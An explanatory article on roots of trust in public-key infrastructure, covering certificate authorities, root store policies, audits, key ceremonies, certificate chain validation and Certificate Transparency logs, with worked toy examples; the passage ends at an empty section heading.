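# Roots of trust in public-key infrastructure and hardware attestation, and their use in certifying AI-built AI

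## Why checking has to stop somewhere, and what a root of trust is

A root of trust is a component, key or organisation that others rely on but nothing else in the system checks. When a web browser opens a secure connection, it normally depends on a certificate authority, an organisation that signs statements about which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Many laptops and servers also depend on a security chip that records which software the machine started. Engineers designate such roots because every check relies on something, and checking that thing means relying on something else, so the checking has to stop somewhere.

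Someone who downloads the Windows installer for the programming language Python wants to know that the file came from the Python developers and that nobody altered it on the way. Windows checks the file's digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. To check the signature, Windows needs the matching public key and evidence that this key belongs to the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit body behind the language. That evidence is a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate, so Windows needs the CA's public key to check it, and that key comes in another certificate, which is also signed. The series ends at a certificate that Windows accepts because Microsoft put it on a list.

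### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Its value for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while its value for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result. The function is useful for security because it is infeasible to find a file that matches a given value. For SHA-256, doing so by trial and error would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Finding any two files that share a value would take fewer attempts, around 2<sup>128</sup>, because each new attempt can match any earlier one, but this is still infeasible.

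Keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner signs a file by computing its hash and transforming the hash with the private key. Anyone can check the signature by reversing the transformation with the public key and comparing the result with a fresh hash of the file.

An invented example, with numbers far too small for real use, shows the arithmetic:

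1. The toy hash adds up the alphabet positions of the letters in a word and keeps the remainder after division by 33. For "hello" the sum is 8 + 5 + 12 + 12 + 15 = 52, so the hash is 19.
2. The signer picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. Those two numbers are the public key.
3. The private key is the exponent 7. The signer finds it from the primes: 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
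4. Signing means raising the hash to the private exponent. 19<sup>7</sup> leaves a remainder of 13 on division by 33, so the signature is 13.
5. The recipient raises 13 to the public exponent. 13<sup>3</sup> = 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19, and 19 is the hash of "hello". The check passes. Had someone changed the word to "hallo", its hash would be 15 and the check would fail.

This is the RSA signature scheme without the padding that real implementations add. The private key stays secret because it is hard to split the product back into its primes. Anyone can do that with 33, but no known method can do it on existing computers for the products in real keys, which have more than 600 digits.

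In the toy hash, "olleh" has the same letters as "hello" and therefore the same hash, so a signature on "hello" is also valid for "olleh", even though the signer never saw it. A signature is reliable only as long as nobody can find a second file with the same hash, and hash functions lose that property as attacks improve. In January 2016, Dower (2016), in *New Authenticode certificate*, warned the other Python developers that the Python Software Foundation's signing certificate used SHA-1, an older hash function that Windows had just deprecated. Releases with a timestamp from before 1 January would still run, perhaps with a warning. Windows would block the next releases, though users could bypass the block, unless the foundation moved to SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256.

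A certificate is a signed statement about a key. Suppose a certificate authority (CA) writes "the public key (33, 3) belongs to Example Software Ltd until 31 December 2027", hashes that sentence and signs the hash with its own private key. A relying party, meaning the person or program that acts on the certificate, can check the sentence with the CA's public key. If the check passes, the relying party knows that the CA tied this name to this key, but not whether Example Software is honest or writes good software.

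### On for ever, in a circle, or to a stop

A series in which each check needs another can go only three ways. The first is to continue without end, which no computer or auditor can do. In practice, someone who refuses to name a stopping point still stops when time or money runs out, at a point that nobody chose or is guarding.

A chain of checks can also loop back to where it began. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous web use, offers a signature file beside each download, and its *How to verify Tor Browser's signature* explains how to use the file. The user first has to fetch the developers' public key, and one source for it is a server that the project itself runs. An intruder who controlled both the download page and the key server could replace the browser, the signature and the key together, and every check would pass. Such loops are easy to forge, because anyone can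 generate two key pairs in a few seconds and use each to sign a certificate for the other. The internet standard for checking certificates, *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), therefore forbids a certificate from appearing twice in one chain.

The remaining possibility is that the chain of justification stops. Foundationalism is the philosophical view that some beliefs are justified without depending on other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately rest on these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the usual argument for this view, which works by ruling out the other two possibilities. Both have defenders. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as a web, and infinitists deny that an endless series is a defect. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that justification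 must have foundations if there is any justification at all, which would not persuade a thorough sceptic.

The coherentists' counterpart in security practice is cross-checking. The Tor developers' key is also on a public key server outside the project, where users can look it up by its fingerprint, a 40-digit hash of the key. If a user compares fingerprints from two unrelated places, the intruder has to control both to go unnoticed. But each place has a root of its own, such as the CA behind the secure connection to it, so checking still stops, at several roots instead of one.

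### A stop that somebody chose

Engineers claim less for a root of trust than philosophers claim for a foundation. They choose the root, document it, keep it small enough to examine, and protect it, without claiming that it is self-evident or proved.

In Cooper and colleagues' standard, the starting point of a chain, called the trust anchor, is an input to the checking procedure, and its selection is "a matter of policy". The procedure runs identically whichever anchor the relying party supplies, so it cannot distinguish a good anchor from a bad one. If an attacker's key is loaded as the anchor, every correctly formed certificate that the attacker signs will pass. The anchor consists of a name, an algorithm, a public key and sometimes some parameters. It often comes packaged as a self-signed certificate, meaning one signed with its own key. The standard rightly doesn't count this certificate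 as part of the chain, because the self-signature shows only that whoever made the certificate held the private key. The anchor's authority comes from its delivery through a separate, dependable channel.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary that collects definitions of *trust anchor* from its publications. One is "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed". Another, from its digital identity guidelines, describes a key that people trust because a manufacturer built it into hardware or software, or because it came securely by a separate route, rather than because another trusted party vouches for it. The definitions differ on whether the anchor is an organisation, its key or its certificate. Anyone running a scheme has to protect these in different ways, because an organisation can become careless without losing control of its key, or have its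 key copied by a thief despite being careful.

"Root of trust" is the broader term and the usual one for devices. NIST gives two definitions of *roots of trust*. The shorter is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted", and the longer is "highly reliable" hardware, firmware and software components that perform specific, critical security functions. A definition from two international standards, reproduced in the *root of trust* entry of AKIT, an Estonian dictionary of information security, adds that such a component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

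Relying on fewer components reduces the risk of compromise. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), many protection mechanisms depend on software and everything beneath it, and a vulnerability in any of those parts could compromise the mechanism. As an invented example, if a mechanism depends on 20 components, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a flaw that an attacker exploits, the chance that at least one fails in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. With three components, it is about 3%. Real components share code and suppliers, so their failures are not independent, and the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. Designers often put the remaining few components in hardware because, according to the same NIST page, malware then cannot tamper with the functions they perform.

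### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, calling a component trusted means that security depends on it, whereas in everyday English it is praise. Anderson (2020), *What Is Security Engineering?*, a textbook chapter, adopts the usage of the US National Security Agency (NSA), in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson's example is an NSA employee observed selling key material to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet. Unless the agency authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy. People who buy or certify systems will also meet other meanings. Anderson notes that in companies, a trusted system may just mean one "which we can insure".

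In this usage, NIST's "implicitly trusted" describes a root's position in the system. Its designers still have to make it "highly reliable", because relying on a component does not make it reliable. It also follows that a designer can make a system safer without improving any of its parts, by reducing the number of parts that can break it.

Something can also be trustworthy but not trusted, as an example from the Python project shows. On 29 August 2025, Larson (2025), in *Windows code signing certificates for Python 3.12.8, 3.13.1 revoked*, announced that the certificate behind two Windows releases had been revoked, or declared invalid before it expired. Someone had reported malicious software that seemed to carry Python's signature. Python Security Response Team's *Windows code signing certificates for Python 3.12.8, 3.13.1 revoked* later reported that no compromise had occurred and that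 a scanning tool had made an error. Revocation cannot be undone, so the signatures on the two releases remain invalid, even though the team considers its certificates and signing processes trustworthy and knows of no issue with either release.

### Three questions to ask of any root

The same three questions apply to a CA, a security chip or a signing key: what exactly does the root certify, who chose it, and what happens when it fails? They also apply when AI systems build and check other AI systems.

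In the Python case, the malware's makers had packaged it with official Python files. The scanning tool found Python's public certificate inside and wrongly identified the malware as signed by Python's developers. Anyone can copy a certificate. Only a valid signature over the file itself connects that file with the holder of the private key, and even then it shows only where the file came from, not that it is safe. People make the same kind of error about whole systems. Anderson mentions systems that vendors advertised as secure, or that were even certified as secure, because the hardware was. These systems broke badly once a particular application ran on them.

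Several parties may have chosen the root, and the person who bears the loss is often not one of them. Microsoft decides which CAs Windows accepts, and the Python Software Foundation chose one of those CAs to buy its certificate from. The user who runs the installer made neither choice, and most users will never learn the CA's name. A Tor user who compares fingerprints by hand has more say but must do more work. Whoever chose a root may also have reasons to keep it that have little to do with how well it performs. This is why Anderson counts incentives, the motives of the people who guard and maintain a system, as part of security alongside policy, mechanism and assurance.

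The damage from a failure generally grows with the number of things that depend on the failed part. The 2025 revocation affected only two releases, because the project's signing system generates new certificates frequently, and users could move to 3.12.10 or 3.13.7. A problem with a CA can affect all of its customers. In August 2017, Dower (2017), in *Python's Windows code-signing certificate*, told colleagues that StartCom, the CA the foundation then used, was losing its trusted status on Windows. Windows would treat any StartCom certificate issued after 26 September as invalid. The foundation's certificate ran until February 2019, so it had time to find another CA. The retirement of the SHA-1 hash function affected every publisher that used it, whichever CA they had picked.

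Python could replace the part that failed each time. Some roots cannot be replaced, and WebOfTrust's *root-of-trust*, an entry in a glossary for designers of digital identity systems, calls only those roots "primary". If a manufacturer fixes a key permanently in a chip and the key leaks, no software update can change it, so the owner has to replace the chip or stop relying on it.

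## Choosing root certificate authorities and checking a certificate against them

The makers of browsers and operating systems choose the roots for websites. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each run a root programme, a team with published rules that decides which CAs its software accepts. The resulting list of root certificates is called the root store. *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs* (Wilson, 2025) reports that Mozilla's store had 144 roots trusted for websites and 134 trusted for email. Some roots were in both groups, and one CA operator can have several roots, so there are fewer organisations than these figures suggest.

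Mozilla's decisions also affect people who don't use Firefox, because Mozilla publishes the store in an open-source library that other companies build into their products. Copying the list is risky because root programmes attach limits to some roots, such as a date after which newly issued certificates are not trusted, and a plain file of certificates omits those limits. Filippo Valsorda, replying to Wilson's announcement, warned that developers would certainly use Mozilla's conveniently formatted file without applying the limits.

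### How a CA gets into a root store

Under Mozilla's current root store policy, an application goes as follows:

1. The CA generates its root key while an auditor watches. Since July 2026, Mozilla has accepted applications only for keys that are at most five years old.
2. Independent auditors examine the CA's operations at least once a year from the day it generated the key, with no gaps between the periods they cover.
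3. The CA publishes a certification practice statement, which describes how it checks applicants and how it issues and revokes certificates.
4. The CA files its application in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the root programmes share. If it wants to vouch for websites, it must also run public test sites whose certificates it renews automatically at least every 30 days.
5. Mozilla checks the documents, and anyone may comment in a public discussion.
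6. Mozilla decides, without charging a fee. Anyone who objects can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders.

Most of the waiting happens before the public discussion. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 30 applications in March 2026. Ten CAs were still supplying data, Mozilla was verifying the information from 15 more, and only one application was under public discussion. Approved roots can also wait for a software release. Apple's representative told the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, that Apple releases new roots only around March and September (*2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67*, 2026). One root had just missed a release and had to wait for the next.

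A root programme can refuse a CA that meets its published criteria. Mozilla reserves the right to do so without giving reasons. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) makes inclusion depend on whether a root's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. This discretion lets a programme reject a CA that has good paperwork but a bad record. It also gives four organisations a great deal of power over who can do business as a CA.

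The European Union has tried to move some of that power to governments. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) reports that EU rules oblige browsers to display certain website certificates on the basis of government certification, and that Mozilla objected to this as "forced website certificate whitelisting by government dictate". Mozilla argued that its own programme has stricter audits and more public oversight. It has an interest in the outcome, since the rules limit its discretion, but a root programme does lose its main sanction, removal, if a law obliges the browser to keep a root.

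A store also needs a record of why each root is in it. *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process* (Wilson, 2026) presented a new format for application reports. In response, Aaron Gable of the Internet Security Research Group, a CA operator, asked whether the reports would still be available in twenty years to someone curious about an old root.

### What the criteria test, and what they miss

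In 2011 someone submitted a satirical application asking Mozilla to add a root certificate for "Honest Achmed's Used Cars and Certificates". Mozilla's record of it, *Add Honest Achmed's root certificate*, answers the official checklist item by item. Achmed's customers are "absolutely anyone who'll give us money". He promises to verify that each payment clears before he issues a certificate. His uncles will also issue certificates, and may invite friends to join them. Under "Audits", the uncles vouch for him. Mozilla closed the request as invalid.

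Most of the jokes correspond to a rule in Mozilla's current policy. A CA must use an independent source to confirm everything an applicant tells it, so checking the payment is not enough. Auditors must be independent and qualified, so the uncles could not do the audit. The uncles' friends would need intermediate certificates. The CA must disclose each of these within seven days of creating it and have it audited unless technical limits restrict it.

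Achmed's answer under "Impact to Mozilla Users" is harder to deal with. He plans to sell so many certificates so quickly that he becomes "too big to fail", after which the rest of the application won't matter. No audit tests for such a plan, so an applicant with a real auditor, serious documents and working checks could meet the written criteria and still have it. Under Google Chrome's policy, a root's value depends mainly on how much websites and users rely on it, so a CA's value grows along with the damage from removing it. Size doesn't fully protect a CA, since browsers eventually distrusted Symantec, then one of the largest. But when a browser maker removes a popular CA, its own users see the error pages.

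### What an audit shows

Auditors test a CA against either the WebTrust criteria, which come from the accountancy profession, or those of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). For a CA that certifies websites, Mozilla requires either an ETSI audit or at least three WebTrust audits, covering general operations, network security and the Baseline Requirements. The Baseline Requirements are the CA/Browser Forum's common rules for issuing website certificates. Google points out that no single organisation can grant exceptions to them. Each root programme can, however, add stricter rules.

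A CA hires its own auditor, and the public audit report contains little besides the auditor's conclusion. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* criticizes such reports for giving only limited visibility into which controls the auditor tested and how. For audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, website CAs will therefore need a Detailed Controls Report, which lists the controls, the tests and the results. CAs do not have to publish this report, but they must give it to Mozilla within 30 days of a request.

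Another proposal would have made auditors disclose how they choose the samples they test. Without that information, a reader can't tell how many certificates the auditor tested before issuing a clean report. According to the CA/Browser Forum minutes, an auditor from the accounting firm BDO objected at the March 2026 meeting that CAs differ too much for a simple rule, and the CCADB's representatives agreed to drop the requirement until someone could define it better.

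Audits do find problems. In 2026 the CA Certainly discovered during its annual WebTrust audit that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their expected log entries. The CA had been testing its capacity by issuing 280 to 360 certificates a second, and the logging system could not keep up, djeffery reported to Mozilla in *Certainly*. Of the 75 compliance incidents that Wilson counted in March 2026, 19 were audit findings. But years of audits had not prevented the "rampant detectable misissuance" that Sleevi described in *Whats Wrong With the Ecosystem*, a set of slides for an earlier Forum meeting. An audit is fairly good evidence that a CA has working procedures, but weaker evidence that every certificate is correct.

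### Generating and guarding the keys

A CA creates its root key in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses. The key lives in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that generates keys, signs with them on request and is built to resist anyone who tries to extract them. An invented CA, Alder, might proceed like this:

1. Staff bring an HSM and a laptop with no network connection into a locked room. The auditor checks the serial numbers and tamper seals.
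2. One person reads the script aloud, another types the commands, and a witness initials each line.
3. The HSM generates the key pair.
4. The HSM divides the secret that unlocks it among five smart cards, any three of which are sufficient. Five employees put their cards in separate safes.
5. The auditor records the hash of the public key and signs a report.

With this split, a thief needs three cards, and Alder can lose two without losing the key. A root programme can later use the auditor's report to establish how old the key is and who was in the room. The report cannot show that the HSM's manufacturer built the device honestly, so the ceremony also depends on a further root of trust, the manufacturer, which the witnesses cannot examine.

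After the ceremony, the HSM goes into a safe. Mozilla forbids roots from issuing certificates directly to customers, so the root signs only a few certificates, for intermediate CAs. The intermediates do the daily signing with keys kept in HSMs connected to the issuing systems. An intermediate's HSM stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the computers that send it requests can still have it sign whatever they like. If that happens, the CA can revoke the intermediate and use the root to certify a new one, without asking every browser to change its root store.

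### Checking that an applicant controls a domain

Most website certificates make only the claim that a key belongs to whoever controls a domain name. The Baseline Requirements list the permitted ways of checking control, and since July 2017, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*, CAs in Mozilla's store have had to use a method from the list. A common one runs without human involvement:

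1. Software on the server for shop.example asks the CA for a certificate.
2. The CA replies with a random value.
3. The software puts that value in a file at a fixed address on shop.example, or in the domain's DNS records. DNS, the domain name system, is the directory that translates names into network addresses.
4. The CA looks for the value. If it is there, the software sends its public key and the CA signs the certificate.

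The private key stays on the server throughout. The check shows who controlled the domain name at that moment, so a fraudster who registers sh0p.example will pass it.

The site has no certificate yet when the CA checks it, so the CA fetches the file over an unprotected connection, and an attacker who can divert the CA's traffic can supply the file and pass the check. CAs must now repeat the check from several distant points on the network, because diverting all of those routes at once is harder. Since 15 March 2026 they have also had to verify DNS signatures where a domain has them. A domain owner can publish a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Other CAs must then refuse, but the record does not stop a CA that an intruder controls.

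### Checking a chain, step by step

Suppose Alder has certified an intermediate CA for a university, and that CA has issued a certificate to the university's library. A browser checks the three certificates, all invented for this example, on 7 October 2026.

| | Root | Intermediate | Site certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Alder Root 1 | University CA | library.uni.example |
| Signer | Alder Root 1 | Alder Root 1 | University CA |
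| Valid | 12 May 2022 to 11 May 2042 | 1 Feb 2025 to 31 Jan 2030 | 1 Sept to 29 Nov 2026 |
| May act as a CA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Path length limit | None | 0 | None |
| Permitted names | Any | uni.example and names under it | Not applicable |

The server sends the intermediate and the site certificate, and the browser has the root already. Following Cooper and colleagues' standard, the browser starts at the root and works towards the site:

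1. *Anchor.* The browser takes the name "Alder Root 1" and its public key from the root store.
2. *Signature.* It checks the intermediate's signature with that key.
3. *Validity.* 7 October 2026 lies between the intermediate's two dates.
4. *Revocation.* The browser looks for the intermediate's serial number among the certificates that Alder has revoked, and does not find it.
5. *Name.* The intermediate names "Alder Root 1" as its signer, which matches the anchor.
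6. *Permission to act as a CA.* The intermediate has signed another certificate, so it must carry a mark that allows this. It does.
7. *Path length.* The limit of 0 means that no further intermediate may come between the University CA and the site certificate. None does.
8. *Name constraints.* The browser notes that everything further down must have a name at or under uni.example.
9. *The site certificate.* The browser repeats steps 2 to 5, now with the University CA's key and name, and confirms that library.uni.example is a permitted name.
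10. *The address.* Finally, the browser compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address bar. This last comparison lies outside the standard's procedure, which establishes only that the chain is sound.

Each check blocks a particular abuse. If a library administrator uses the site's key to sign a certificate for bank.example, step 6 fails because the site's certificate is not a CA certificate. Microsoft had to correct Windows in 2002 because Internet Explorer did not make this check properly. If the University CA signs a certificate for bank.example, the name constraint blocks it. If the University CA creates a second CA for the physics department, certificates issued by that second CA fail the path length check. The library's certificate fails the date check on 30 November.

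Revocation is less dependable than the other checks because it needs up-to-date information. Mozilla requires CAs to reissue their lists of revoked site certificates at least every seven days, and a list may remain valid for up to ten days. Suppose the University CA publishes a list on 3 October that is valid until 13 October, then revokes the library's certificate on 4 October because someone stole the key. A browser that relies on the 3 October list can keep accepting the thief's server for another nine days.

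### Cross-signing

A certificate can have more than one valid chain. Suppose Alder creates a second root, Root 2, in 2027. Existing devices don't have it in their root stores, and some will never receive an update. Alder therefore uses Root 1 to sign a cross-certificate, which is a certificate for Root 2's key. Devices that have Root 2 in their root stores end the chain there, while older devices treat Root 2 as an intermediate and continue to Root 1.

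Google Chrome requires such a cross-certificate before a CA applies to replace a root. The CA then has 90 days from the new root's release to move its issuing to that root. Chrome removes the old root from its store when the last certificates issued before that date have expired or been revoked.

CAs cross-sign one another's roots, which lets old devices validate a new CA's certificates before any root programme has accepted that CA. The signer extends the root store's trust to everything below the certificate it signs. According to an incident report in Mozilla's public tracker, the Chrome Root Program told the Japanese CA SECOM in August 2026 that a cross-certificate between two of SECOM's roots had brought intermediate CAs run by another organisation, JPRS, into Chrome's store without authorisation.

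### Any root can vouch for almost any name

The University CA in the example has a name constraint, but most CAs that sell to the public do not. A browser would accept a certificate for a bank from any unconstrained root in its store, even if the bank had chosen a different CA. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a paper on the public logs that record certificates, reports that there are hundreds of root CAs and that each is a single point of failure.

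The weakest root can account for most of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 144 roots that fail independently. In a given year, 143 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of issuing a false certificate for a bank, and one careless root has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance that at least one root does so that year is 1 − (0.9999<sup>143</sup> × 0.95), or about 6.3%. If the careless root were as good as the others, the chance would be about 1.4%. The bank can't reduce either figure by buying its own certificate from a better CA.

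The root programmes are removing roots, which helps. From September 2027, Google Chrome will accept at most two roots per CA owner. This reduces the number of keys a thief could target, but does little to reduce the number of organisations that could make a mistake. Four other designs limit what each root can do or how many roots there are.

Name constraints could apply to roots as well as intermediates. Under one of NIST's definitions, a trust anchor may have constraints that limit its scope. Name constraints suit a university or government whose domain names are all in one part of the DNS. A CA that sells worldwide has customers under nearly every top-level domain, so a constraint that permitted all their names would exclude almost nothing.

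With key pinning, a site tells browsers which keys to accept for it, and the browser rejects a certificate with any other key, even if an approved CA issued it. Chrome's built-in pins for Google's own sites helped expose a false certificate from the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011. A later standard let every site set its own pins, which proved dangerous. An operator who lost the pinned keys locked returning visitors out until the pins expired, and an intruder who briefly controlled a site could set pins to shut its owner out. Chrome's developers dropped support for these site-set pins within a few years.

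DNSSEC, the system for signing DNS records, has one root key. The holder of that key signs the keys for endings such as .org, whose operator signs the keys for names under .org, and so on. Site owners can publish their website's key in their signed records, and then only the operators above them in the hierarchy can forge it, not the operators of other countries' endings. However, owners can't choose another root, and they can avoid a bad operator only by changing their site's name. Replacing the root key is also difficult, because every relying party has to change at about the same time. Huston (2022), in *RPKI and Trust Anchors*, called the one replacement so far "a tricky affair". The major browsers have not adopted DNSSEC as a substitute for CAs.

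RPKI, the resource public-key infrastructure, certifies who holds which internet addresses, so that networks can reject false claims about where to send traffic. Five regional registries allocate the addresses, and each registry's root certificate claims the entire address space, not just the addresses that registry allocates. Huston explains why with the example of a block of addresses that moves from a network in one region to a network in another. If every root covers everything, the registries issue two new certificates and revoke two old ones, and the roots stay the same. If each root lists only its own registry's addresses, both roots have to change as well, and the transfer takes eight steps, including two pauses, preferably of days, so that relying parties can catch up. With many transfers under way at once, the roots would be changing constantly.

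The operator of a single root above the five registries would have to either approve each transfer, which Huston doubts the regional communities would accept, or leave the registries to certify one another in ever longer chains. He concludes that only the five-root design is feasible given the institutions involved. His argument is convincing on stability, but five roots reproduce the web's weakness on a smaller scale, since a serious error at any one registry could affect addresses anywhere.

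### Objections from 2000

In 2000 the cryptographers Carl Ellison and Bruce Schneier published *Ten Risks of PKI*, an essay directed at vendors of public-key infrastructure (PKI), the system of certificate authorities (CAs) and certificates. They asked who had given CAs their authority, and observed that guarding a key well does not make a company an authority on what its certificates claim. If a CA certified a name such as John Robinson, the relying party might not know which John Robinson was meant. CAs also did not control domain names, so they were not authorities on who owned them.

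Root programmes have since partly answered the first objection by publishing rules under which CAs gain authority and can lose it, although users still have no say. The industry dealt with the objection about names mostly by certifying less. Domain names are unique, and automated checks test whether an applicant controls one without identifying the applicant. Browsers once highlighted certificates that also confirmed a company's legal identity, but most had stopped by the time the EU drafted its rules, as *OpenID for European Digital Identity* recounts.

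Ellison and Schneier also asked how secure the verifying computer was, since an attacker might add a root to its list. That risk remains, and many companies add a root to their employees' computers themselves, often to inspect encrypted traffic. Protecting the list requires some assurance about the software on the computer.

Their remaining doubts included how CAs identified applicants, handled revocation and decided on a key's lifetime. The Baseline Requirements now set rules for all three. The rules on identification and revocation still depend on CAs following them correctly, but a browser can enforce a lifetime limit by reading the certificate's dates.

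### Certificates that last 47 days

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages. The limits are 200, 100 and finally 47 days, according to Encryption Consulting, which advises companies on certificates. The same ballot limits how long a CA may reuse an earlier check of domain control.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check |
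|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The two limits add together. Suppose a CA checked a domain on day 0 and the owner sold it on day 1. Under the old limits, the seller could have obtained a new certificate on day 398, based on that check, and used it until day 796. From 2029, the same seller's last certificate will expire by day 57. A stolen key also becomes useless sooner, even in browsers that never receive notice of the revocation.

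The drawback of shorter certificate lifetimes is more frequent renewal. An organisation with 1,000 certificates needed about 920 renewals a year under the 398-day limit, and will need at least 7,800 under the 47-day limit. Few organisations will manage that by hand, which is one reason root programmes require CAs to support automatic renewal. Encryption Consulting cites a survey by the CA DigiCert in which nearly half of enterprises reported downtime from certificate problems in the past year. Both companies sell products or advice for this problem, so the figure deserves some caution.

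Roots last much longer, but Mozilla and Chrome now stop trusting a root for websites once its key is 15 years old, with a transition for older ones. Under the schedule in Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, roots with keys from 2006 and 2007 lost that trust in April 2026. Old roots also keep old practices in use. For example, Google Chrome's *moving forward together*, a statement of the programme's plans, notes that SHA-1 still appears in unexpired CA certificates that Chrome trusts.

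Automation has also changed the mistakes that CAs make. Wilson observed in March 2026 that incidents used to come from manual errors, and now come more often from how CAs design and configure their systems. A wrong rule in an issuing system affects every certificate the system produces until someone notices, rather than the single certificate a manual error usually affects.

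## Recording every certificate in public logs

A CA's mistake lasts until someone notices it, and domain owners, who have the most reason to look for false certificates, used to have no public record to check. In 2011 an intruder used the keys of the Dutch CA DigiNotar to issue hundreds of false certificates, which attackers could show only to their victims. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs in which certificates must appear before browsers that enforce CT accept them. The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

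CT leaves the root stores as they are. A CA can still issue a certificate for almost any name, but the domain's owner can now find out. The first standard, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), describes an experimental protocol that would let anyone audit what CAs do. A later revision, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), describes how browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log, which would force CAs to log all of them. The revision formally replaced the first standard, but browsers still use the original formats.

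### One hash for a whole log

A log uses a Merkle tree so that anyone can check one certificate without downloading every entry, as they would have to with a single hash of a plain list. The log hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left. This root hash summarises the log's contents and is unrelated to a root CA.

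In a toy example, a log holds eight certificates, A to H, each with a hash below 97. To combine two hashes, the log doubles the left one, triples the right one, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. A and B have hashes 11 and 42, so the sum is 2 × 11 + 3 × 42 = 148 and their combined hash is 51.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | A = 11, B = 42, C = 7, D = 63, E = 28, F = 90, G = 17, H = 60 |
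| Pairs | AB = 51, CD = 9, EF = 35, GH = 20 |
| Halves | ABCD = 32, EFGH = 33 |
| Root hash | 66 |

The log signs the root hash together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is a tree head.

Suppose someone holds certificate F and the tree head, and wants proof that F is in the log. The log supplies three hashes: E (28), GH (20) and ABCD (32). The checker then works up the tree:

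1. Hashing F gives 90.
2. E goes on the left: 2 × 28 + 3 × 90 = 326, which leaves 35.
3. GH goes on the right: 2 × 35 + 3 × 20 = 130, which leaves 33.
4. ABCD goes on the left: 2 × 32 + 3 × 33 = 163, which leaves 66, the signed root hash.

If the log had swapped F for a certificate whose hash is 91, the same steps would end at 84. A cheat could easily find other numbers that lead to 66 under the toy rule, but not under SHA-256, the hash function real logs use. Anyone writing a checker can test it against the real hashes of another eight-entry tree in Debian's copy of Chrome's test code, *ct_log_verifier_unittest.cc*.

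A second kind of proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the checker saved an older tree head from when the log held just A to F. Six entries don't pair off evenly, so the log needs a rule for splitting them. Laurie (2012), in *Certificate Transparency*, an early draft of the standard, puts the largest power of two smaller than the total on the left. That gives ABCD and EF, and the old root hash was 2 × 32 + 3 × 35 = 169, which leaves 72. The log now supplies ABCD (32), EF (35) and GH (20):

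1. The checker combines ABCD with EF and gets 72, the old root hash.
2. The checker combines EF with GH to get 33, then ABCD with 33 to get 66, the new root hash.

Both results depend on the same two hashes for the first six entries, so those entries have not changed.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof needs three hashes in a log of eight entries and 30 in a log of a billion, because 2<sup>30</sup> is about 1.07 billion. Thirty SHA-256 hashes take up 960 bytes.

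### From the CA to the owner's monitor

The invented CA Alder issues a logged certificate for shop.example as follows:

1. Alder checks that the applicant controls the domain.
2. Alder prepares a precertificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a mark that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to at least two logs.
3. Each log checks that the precertificate leads to a root on the log's own list, which keeps out junk. It replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, 24 hours in the original design.
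4. Alder puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
5. A visitor's browser checks the chain of certificates, then checks the timestamps with the logs' public keys, which came with the browser. It does not contact the logs.
6. Each log adds the entry to its tree and signs a new tree head.
7. A monitor, a program that the domain owner runs or pays for, downloads new entries and searches them for shop.example. If it finds a certificate that the owner did not order, the owner asks Alder to revoke it and informs the root programmes.

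Logging detects false certificates but does not prevent them. The log may take a day to add the entry, and a browser may rely on a revocation list for up to ten days, so an attacker can use a false certificate for more than a week even if the monitor works perfectly. Logging also reduces privacy, because anyone can read the names of an organisation's servers in the logs, including names it never meant to make public.

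Chrome and Apple's software have required logging since 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers since 2025. Chrome exempts certificates issued under roots that a company has installed on its own machines. Most other software that checks certificates, such as command-line download tools, accepts a certificate without any timestamps from logs.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

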